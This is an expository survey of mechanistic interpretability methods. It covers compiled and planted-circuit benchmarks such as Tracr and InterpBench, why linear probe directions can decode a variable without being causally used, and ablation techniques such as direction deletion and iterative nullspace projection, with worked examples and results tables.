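Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. Each variable also keeps its own dimensions through every layer, even the layers that don't use it, and those dimensions line up with the axes of the residual stream. Someone could read the values of `is_x` directly from the activations without any interpretability method. Researchers think trained networks store many variables in superposition, with overlapping directions that let a network store more variables than it has dimensions.

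Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained a single matrix to do this, keeping all other weights fixed, with the objective of matching the original model's output and the output of each layer. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't distinguish, and the dimensions for positions overlapped.

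But compressing a compiled model can change its mechanism, so that the compiler's labels no longer describe how it works. One compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original model stored each token's destination by setting one of several dimensions to 1, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single number.

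Compressing a compiled program may not produce much superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compressed compiled programs for reversing and sorting a sequence, and estimated how many separate features the models were using. The reversal program started with 45 dimensions but needed only about 12 features, and sorting needed about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks used the same numbers of features. With fewer dimensions than that, the compressed models lost features and eventually stopped working, instead of packing several features into each dimension. Packing works when most features are inactive on most inputs and so rarely interfere, which isn't true of the features in these small algorithms.

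Language models can now write weights too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), models received a game's description and source code, chose what each hidden unit should compute, and set the weights accordingly. This method could produce more varied test networks than RASP does, but the networks look as artificial as Tracr's. In one, 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, and many were so large that the units worked as on/off switches.

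### Training a network to follow a circuit

The alternative is to let training set the weights but restrict what it can produce. In a simple version of this, Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and penalised any difference between its attention patterns and those of a RASP program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general method, interchange intervention training. The method was meant to produce networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, and other researchers later used it to make test cases.

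The method starts with an algorithm and a plan that assigns each of its variables to some part of the network. Training then uses activation patching. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the algorithm on b, but give one variable V the value it would have on s. Do the same to the network, running it on b with the part assigned to V patched from s. The two outputs should match, and the loss measures how far apart they are:

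L(interchange) = Σ Loss( A(b, V from s), N(b, P(V) from s) )

Here A is the algorithm's output, N is the network's output, P(V) is the part assigned to V, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. If the loss reaches zero, the network responds to these patches exactly as the algorithm does.

Geiger and colleagues show with a very small network why correct outputs aren't enough. The network computes the AND of two bits, p and q, with two hidden units:

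h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which happens only when both bits are 1. In the plan, h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. Patching h₁ from a source with p = 1 and q = 0 into a base with p = 0 and q = 1 gives the algorithm p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ + h₂ is then 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the output is "false". Each unit depends slightly on the other's bit, and h₁ + h₂ exceeds the threshold only with those small contributions. The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible patches, or 81.25%.

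A single training step raised the agreement to 100%, mostly by strengthening each unit's response to its own bit and lowering the threshold. The two weights of 0.05 didn't change, so each unit still responds slightly to the other unit's bit. The score counts matching outputs, so it can be perfect even if a unit doesn't encode only its own variable.

A more serious gap is that this training never patches the parts the plan leaves unassigned. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which the plan assigns to compute the function. Suppose, for instance, that the assigned node outputs 3x, the other two output x + 1 and 1 − x, and the network adds all three to get 3x + 2. Patching the assigned node from a different input s gives 3s + 2, the correct output for s, so the interchange loss is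 zero. Yet the assigned node doesn't supply the 2, and patching either of the others from s changes the network's output. Someone who trusted the plan would mark a method wrong for reporting that those two nodes matter.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which patches an unassigned part U and penalises any change from the correct output y for the base input:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, U from s) )

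A third loss penalizes incorrect outputs when nothing has been patched. The strictness loss still allows unassigned parts to add the same vector on every input, because a patch would replace that vector with an identical one.

### What is in InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled by Tracr, and the other follows a simplified version of the published circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences. The main evaluation used the "Mary and John" model and 16 of the models based on compiled programs, and the remaining 69 came later. The 16 programs include the fraction program above, a program that removes repeated tokens, and a spam detector that looks for keywords. The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads can be left out of the circuit. Most of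 the compiled ones have one or two. Most InterpBench models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card. Larger circuits can take much longer. Mueller and colleagues needed 70 hours on a faster card for their own model of the "Mary and John" task.

Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 models until it passed two tests perfectly on inputs held back from training. Patching an assigned part had to give the same output as the algorithm every time, and patching an unassigned part had to leave the output unchanged every time. They then measured how often patching each part changed the output on test data. In 11 of the 16 models, patching any part of the circuit always changed the output. Patching a part outside the circuit almost never did, and the highest rate was 9%, in the model of the fraction program. In models trained without the strictness loss, patching parts outside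 the circuit often had large effects.

The InterpBench paper also compares histograms of the weights in three models for the fraction program, which are the compiled model, the InterpBench version, and a transformer trained normally on the task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the compiled and normal models but only 0.16 between the InterpBench and normal ones. The InterpBench model therefore lacks the most obvious oddity of compiled models, their unusual distribution of weights. This is weak evidence that its mechanism is like the normal model's, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network without changing the histogram.

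Ablation gave less reassuring results. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one part at a time with zeros, parts outside the circuit affected the output in about half of the 16 models. In the fraction model, zeroing one of these parts changed the output 43% of the time. In the spam detector, zeroing the part in the circuit never changed the output, while zeroing an outside part changed it up to 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Most of the outside parts with large effects had small, fairly steady activations, as one would expect if they were adding a nearly constant vector, which the strictness loss allows.

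Gupta and colleagues also replaced everything outside the circuit at once with mean activations. Two models kept perfect accuracy, but several fell to between 60% and 75%. The fraction model fell to zero when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the right one, and to 84% when it could be off by 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. A constant vector can't explain these drops, since a part that never varies is equal to its own mean. Gupta and colleagues say that replacing many activations together can disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with its normal operation. Even so, some of the outside parts must vary, and their combined effect is much larger than the one-at-a-time tests suggest. For the fraction model at least, the planted circuit is a good approximation to the mechanism, and a method that adds a few extra parts may not be mistaken.

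The training may have allowed this because the strictness loss for the 16 main models patched only one unassigned part at a time. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suspected that two unassigned heads could learn to compensate for each other, like the redundant units in the four-unit OR network. They changed the loss to patch several unassigned parts at once, choosing each with a 50% chance. Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 69 later models.

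### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model does a single task, but a language model does many, often with the same parts. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to plant several circuits that run through the same MLP, hoping to produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. They designed circuits by hand for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. Then they combined the tasks into one algorithm and trained a transformer to follow it. A token at the start of each input specifies the task, and one attention head is meant to read it.

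Patching can combine the task token from one input with the rest of the text from another. The network may then have to check the brackets in a string of letters, which has no right answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced the unusable tokens with random ones from the right task. They got the models to train but ran out of time to check whether any neurons actually responded to several things.

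The plan had been to use the models to test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features. But if an autoencoder failed to find the planted variables, it would be unclear whether the method was poor or the training had not planted the variables as intended.

### Are planted circuits too easy?

The planted circuits are small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labelled 163 parts in 84 circuits from InterpBench, or about two per circuit. The circuits are also less varied than the number of models suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, also examined 84 models and excluded one as defective and 48 because they had the same circuit as one of eight others. This overlap is unsurprising, since many of the tasks, such as doubling, squaring or taking the cosine of each number,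 need only a lookup in one MLP. Anders and Garriga-Alonso, who looked at the earlier models, thought that some did not work as intended and that others had only memorised their answers.

Making more networks with a known mechanism isn't easy. Tan and colleagues tried to train models for another 30 programs, but 21 of the models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

Planted circuits are also much easier to tell apart from the rest of the network than circuits in language models are, which makes them an easier test for interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues patched parts of the small version of GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task. Patching a part inside the published circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a part outside it, and some outside parts had larger effects than some inside ones. (These figures exclude the first MLP, which had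 a very large effect but wasn't covered by the original analysis.) In their planted version of the task, the typical figure was 99% for a part inside the circuit and zero for a part outside it.

The usual defence of these easy tests is that failing one is informative. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is a good argument for methods meant to work on any network. If a circuit finder misses one of two parts in a tiny transformer, researchers need a very good explanation for the failure before they rely on it for a large one.

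A method may fail on a planted network because it depends on something that only real networks have, as Lindner and colleagues admit. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find many rarely active features, and a model that does one small task has hardly any. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation for that reason. They also noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on other networks. So a failure counts against a method only if the planted network has the properties the method depends on.

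It is hard to make these networks more like ordinary ones without losing the known mechanism. A network trained freely may not learn the expected algorithm, and forcing it to learn that algorithm may make it unusual. One compromise is to train a network normally on data from a hidden Markov model, a random process with an unobserved state. This gives researchers a variable they can calculate, but not a known circuit.

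Success on planted circuits is harder to interpret than failure, and the available evidence suggests that it only partly carries over to other networks. Gupta and colleagues tested an automated search method on compiled and trained models, and it usually identified the parts of a circuit at least as well in the compiled model as in the trained one. The difference may be larger for language models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by search methods, and checked whether the more faithful circuit also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. With activations from other inputs as replacements, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained language models. The two sets also differ in their tasks, so the greater realism of the language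 models may not explain the whole gap, but an error rate measured on planted circuits is probably too low for a language model.

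## Linear probes: what can be read and what is used

A linear probe predicts a variable by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The weights define a direction, which may have no effect on the network's output even when the probe predicts the variable almost perfectly. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they conclude, as they often do, that the network stores the variable along that direction. For probes that predict a number, such as a year, the formula for the weights shows how an accurate probe can have a direction with no effect on the output.

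### How a probe gets its weights

Suppose aⱼ is the activation on example j and fⱼ is the value of the variable. The probe predicts w · aⱼ + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Ordinary least squares chooses the w and b that minimise the total squared error:

L = Σⱼ (w · aⱼ + b − fⱼ)²

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. The researcher sets its strength by choosing a number λ:

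L(ridge) = L + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Subtracting the averages from the activations and from the variable makes b zero, so the rest of the derivation leaves it out.

The solution is easier to see along a dataset's principal directions. These are perpendicular axes chosen so that the activations' coordinates along any two of them are uncorrelated. With these axes, the products between different directions add up to zero when the square is multiplied out, and the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction. If zⱼ is the coordinate along one direction and w is now the single weight on it, that problem is to minimise

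L(w) = Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the slope to zero gives w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by n, the number of examples, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the variable, and the variance is the coordinate's own.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) use this formula in *Pretty Linear Liars* to explain why least-squares probes go wrong. Without the ridge penalty, the weight equals the correlation between the coordinate and the variable, multiplied by the variable's standard deviation and divided by the coordinate's. A direction along which the activations hardly vary therefore gets a large weight unless its correlation with the variable is correspondingly small. Even an unrelated direction typically has a chance correlation of about 1/√n in a sample of n examples, or 0.011 for 8,000 examples. The ridge penalty limits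 the weight by keeping the formula's denominator from falling below λ/n.

For example, a variable might have a variance of 1 and two principal directions, and the network might use only the high-variance direction.

| | High-variance direction | Low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.001 |
| Correlation with the variable | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.9 | 50 |
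| Ridge weight, λ/n = 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.005 |

The least-squares probe points 89° away from the high-variance direction, even though nearly all its accuracy comes from that direction. Its weight on the low-variance coordinate is 50, but that coordinate varies by 0.001, so it adds only about 0.05 to a typical prediction. Steering the network with this probe would have almost no effect, because the smallest edit that raises the probe's prediction by 1 moves the activation by 0.02 along the low-variance direction and by less than 0.001 along the high-variance one. The ridge probe points within 1° of the high-variance direction, and its mean squared error is 0.190, compared with 0.188 for the least-squares probe.

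### A variable that can be calculated

Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this explanation on a small transformer trained to predict the symbols printed by a hidden Markov model with three states. At each step, the model stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and prints one of three symbols, which matches its state with probability 0.85. Someone who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state, and these three probabilities are the belief state. If the first symbol is A, the belief state is 0.85 for A's state and 0.075 for each of the others, and the next symbol is A again with probability 0.67.

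An ideal predictor needs to remember only the belief state. The ground truth is therefore the belief state, which researchers can calculate, and the correct output for each of its values.

Shai and colleagues had trained the four-layer network and shown that linear probes recover the belief state almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues ran it on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and fitted least-squares and ridge probes to its final activations. The probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the belief state. They then edited the activations to move a probe's reading to a new belief state, and compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those the new state implies. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of probabilities.

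For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by training on the results of swapping activations. The belief state has two degrees of freedom, so each method finds a plane in the small transformer. The angles in the table are therefore between planes.

| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained result |
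|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, intervention-trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

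In the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted the belief state about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its intervention loss was over 100 times higher. A single principal direction of the activations accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. The activations' standard deviation along that direction was about a billionth, small enough for floating-point rounding errors to matter. Sampling error can't explain the covariance along it, since the data included every sequence, and Emneby and colleagues do not settle what does.

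The Llama-2-7B rows come from a similar test on a real language model. Each prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted was the decade. The researchers fitted probes for the birth year to 8,000 of these prompts. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's average prediction was from the second person's decade. The mechanism is unknown, but earlier work had shown that some direction controls the answer. Using the least-squares direction did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The ridge direction reduced the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7, which is only partial control.

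Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different penalties λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, so they did not find the good direction by decoding alone. Probe loss rose steadily with λ, so choosing by probe loss would have meant using no penalty. Testing the probes on new examples would have helped in Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's error jumped from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people while the ridge probe's barely changed. It would not have helped in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe still predicted held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe did.

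The researchers tested whether the many directions weighted by the least-squares probe affect the output in combination, even though they have no effect individually. They ran the intervention-trained search within the 100 most heavily weighted directions in Llama-2-7B and found nothing that moved the output. Ridge's direction in Llama-2-7B largely ignored the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times more variance, so ridge doesn't simply pick whatever varies most. Still, the formula shows only that least squares is prone to this failure. The evidence that ridge finds directions the network uses comes from these two networks, and most probes in practice predict categories, which the derivation doesn't cover.

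### Weights that cancel noise

Decoders can also mislead when no direction has a tiny variance and there is plenty of data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels from a brain:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose one channel records x₁ = s + d and another records x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two channels look equally important, but x₂ contains none of the signal, and the decoder uses it only to cancel the disturbance.

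In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but the decoder gives it twice the weight of the useful channel. Including it raises the decoder's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92 because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

Haufe's remedy for a single decoder is to calculate the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. These covariances form the activation pattern, which shows where the decoded signal appears in the data. In the heartbeat example, if s and d are independent, x₁ has a covariance equal to the variance of s, and x₂ has a covariance of zero. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels with a planted signal. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A ridge-type penalty raised this to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

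As the ridge penalty λ grows, a probe's weights become proportional to each activation entry's covariance with the variable. Haufe's correction gives the same direction when applied to a least-squares probe. For a yes/no variable, this direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) cites Haufe's argument as the reason for building steering directions from class averages instead of probe weights.

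In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between the best decoder and the class difference in three language models. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the class difference than the best direction for probing was. Sometimes an intermediate direction steered best. For sentiment, one had a 27–56% stronger effect than the class difference, although this advantage shrank or vanished when they used matching texts for probing and steering. In the Llama-2-7B birth-year test, interventions also worked less well once λ passed a certain value.

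An activation pattern is still correlational. In the four-unit network from the first section, it would give the idle copy h₃ the same value as the two working units. It can also miss a part that the network uses. If a network subtracted x₂ from x₁ to recover s, patching x₂ would change the output even though x₂ carries no signal.

### Earlier checks on probes

Researchers worried about probes well before these results, at first because a powerful probe might learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using part-of-speech tagging on the language model ELMo. They built a control task by giving every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

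| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The large MLP probe's high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did almost as well on random tags. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

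*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The two tasks therefore differ in whether context matters, as well as in whether the network could have learned them. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the property.

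Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested more directly whether networks use what probes can read, by training networks on tasks that didn't need a particular property. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on one such network still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

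Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. Starting from random vectors instead cut the accuracy to about 63% in both networks, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task from strings of letters. The network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could be trained to detect it with accuracy far above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded the c less well, though they did the main task equally well. A network with spare capacity may simply retain details of its input that the task doesn't require.

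The same problem arises when researchers use probes to check a circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. Probes were generally more accurate on components inside its circuit than on those outside it, but the difference was rarely statistically significant, and accuracy was still high outside the circuit.

### Mismatches in both directions

A variable can also be hard for a probe to read in a place where changing the activation changes the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects in simple images. The network has a position for each patch of the image and an extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. The study uses the measured effect of patching activations as its ground truth.

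The researchers took an image with two objects and removed one to make a second image. They patched the one-object run by copying in the activation at the remaining object's position from the two-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although the object looked the same in both images. Linear probes at object positions in these layers could recover the count only weakly. In the final layers, probes at these positions were over 90% accurate, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probes could also recover the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

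The network's design explains part of this. In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier takes only the CLS token as input, so after the last attention layer the tokens at an object's position cannot affect the answer, however much information they hold. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, which would explain why patching it there has little effect.

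The strong effect of the middle-layer object positions is harder to explain. These positions may carry only a rough trace of the count. In one test with four objects, patching up to three of them together raised the answer but never restored it to four. Alternatively, they may encode the count in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a weak probe result doesn't show that a position is irrelevant.

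A probe may also align with a mix of features, only some of which the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

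Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same when ranked for the probe and for influence on the answer. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Some difference was likely because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. A more informative comparison selected features without any information about the answer. Choosing them by their contribution to the probe's reading, which also depends on how active they are, raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. This fits the pattern in regression probes, where a direction that hardly varies can have a large weight.

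### Choosing a few neurons from many

Some researchers use probes to find individual neurons responsible for a behaviour. They usually replace the ridge penalty with an L1 penalty (also used in the Lasso), which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets most weights to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the candidates.

Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty is unreliable when the neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the prediction needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or they share it, so small variations in the data determine which neuron is selected. The ridge penalty is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but only ½ if they share it equally, so ridge gives both the same weight. In the four-unit network, an L1 probe for *a* could pick h₁, h₂ or the idle h₃, while a ridge probe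 would weight all three equally.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a claim that a few neurons predict and help cause hallucinations, the false answers that language models make up. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 candidate neurons. The model answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. On trivia questions, a probe that read nine neurons distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biomedical questions, a probe that read eight neurons scored 0.97.

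The probes worked, but the neurons they selected were not special. Of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When the researchers resampled the training data, the overlap between the selected sets averaged only 0.45 to 0.69 (1 would mean identical sets). At most a quarter of the selected neurons also ranked at the top under a ridge-type penalty.

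Silencing the nine neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. This is weak evidence for Cavus and colleagues' claim that the neurons have a causal effect beyond chance. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop, and the significance test compared silencing the nine neurons only with no intervention. If the neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out general damage to the model.

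### What a probe does establish

If a probe is accurate on new data and against suitable controls, then a simple function can predict the variable from the activations at that place in the network. This can be an important finding. The small transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, without access to the hidden states, yet its activations encode the ideal belief state almost exactly. The least-squares probe correctly detected this, even though its direction was useless for interventions.

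Accurate decoding is enough for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues contrast a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to decode brain signals accurately, with a surgeon, who has to know which tissue performs a function. A hallucination detector, like the device, only has to decode accurately. The probe that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions without further training, and it would be just as useful if its neurons had been picked arbitrarily from a larger group. But anyone who wants to prevent hallucinations by changing those neurons is in the surgeon's position and needs to find out what changing them does.

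## Ablation: what removing a part shows

Ablation can test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. Researchers remove a part or a direction and usually conclude that the network needed it if the output changes, and didn't need it if the output stays the same.

If the output stays the same after an ablation, the network may still use the deleted information, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation or other parts may make up for the loss. The output may also change even if the network had no use for that information, because the replacement value can itself disrupt the computation.

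### Deleting one direction

A common follow-up to a linear probe is to delete the direction it found. If h is an activation and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

For example, the activation (3, 1) has the value 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has the value 0 along that direction. The part of the activation perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

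Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this deletion really removes a variable. The networks had to track a state while reading a sequence. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects, and the state is their current order, one of six. In the bracket task, the state is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network four times on each task, for 60 runs in total. These were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a running memory instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks. The ground truth is the state, which can be calculated at every position, but the circuits that track it are unknown.

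After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. A probe for a state with many values uses several directions, and a new probe could still read the state after Jiang deleted all of them at once.

Jiang explains this with an activation that holds a yes/no variable y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails at its task if later layers use the first copy, but performs as before if they use the second. The activation still contains y, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

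Deleting one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, although a new probe could still read the state as well as before. On the other two tasks, the deletion lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. However, a separate control experiment in the paper found larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the effect on that task is uncertain. A large loss shows that the network is sensitive to the deleted direction, but not that it needs the variable.

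Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where deleting a direction will reduce a model's accuracy. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained 24-layer Mamba model on the bracket task, and the probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0%. Deleting the probe's direction in that layer reduced the model's accuracy by 0.7%, while doing the same four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

### Deleting everything a linear probe can read

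Iterative nullspace projection deals with extra copies by repeating the deletion:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Delete the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the combined deletion as a single matrix,

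P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves an activation unchanged and each R picks out the part of it that lies along the directions found in one round. In the two-copy example, the first round removes the first copy and the second round removes the other.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the next step, running the network on the edited activations to see how its behaviour changes. Deleting dozens of directions can damage a network whichever directions they are, so as a control Jiang also deleted random subspaces (randomly chosen sets of directions) of the same size. The losses in the table are shares of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four runs.

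| Network and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Transformer, permutations | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Transformer, brackets | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
| Pretrained Pythia, parity | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 71% | 2% |
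| Pretrained Mamba, parity | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 89% | 1% |

Deleting the whole subspace reversed the conclusion about parity in the two pretrained models. Deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by only 3.6% in Pythia (a transformer) and 0.02% in Mamba, which suggested that they hardly used the state. Mamba's probe direction had no more variance than a random one, much like the least-squares directions that Emneby and colleagues found. Deleting the whole subspace reduced accuracy by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, compared with under 3% for random subspaces. Most of these deletions were still incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. A full erasure would probably reduce accuracy further.

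The large losses on parity and permutations are weak evidence about what earlier layers use, because Jiang mostly deleted the state at or near the last layer. In the pretrained Mamba, only a normalisation step and the output weights come after that layer. The state is also the correct answer, so the output weights act almost like a linear probe for it. If no linear probe can read the state there, the network can hardly give the right answer. The results are still good evidence that deleting one direction is not enough.

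The bracket task is a better test of that, because Jiang deleted the state after the transformer's first layer. Deleting 100 directions from the 128-dimensional activation did great damage even when the directions were random. With only 32 directions, deleting the probe's subspace removed 83% of the accuracy, while deleting a random subspace removed 4%.

In one Mamba run on parity, by contrast, a new probe was almost at chance after 23 deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The state may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, which nullspace projection doesn't prevent. Or the probe may have missed information that the output weights could still use.

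Nullspace projection can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that it makes random changes to activations along with the intended one. Two alternatives were more targeted. Mean projection deletes the differences between class averages, and LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that stops every linear probe from working. Jiang's random subspaces control for the number of deleted directions but not for how much the activations vary along them. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from removing a larger share of the activation.

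### When other parts make up for the loss

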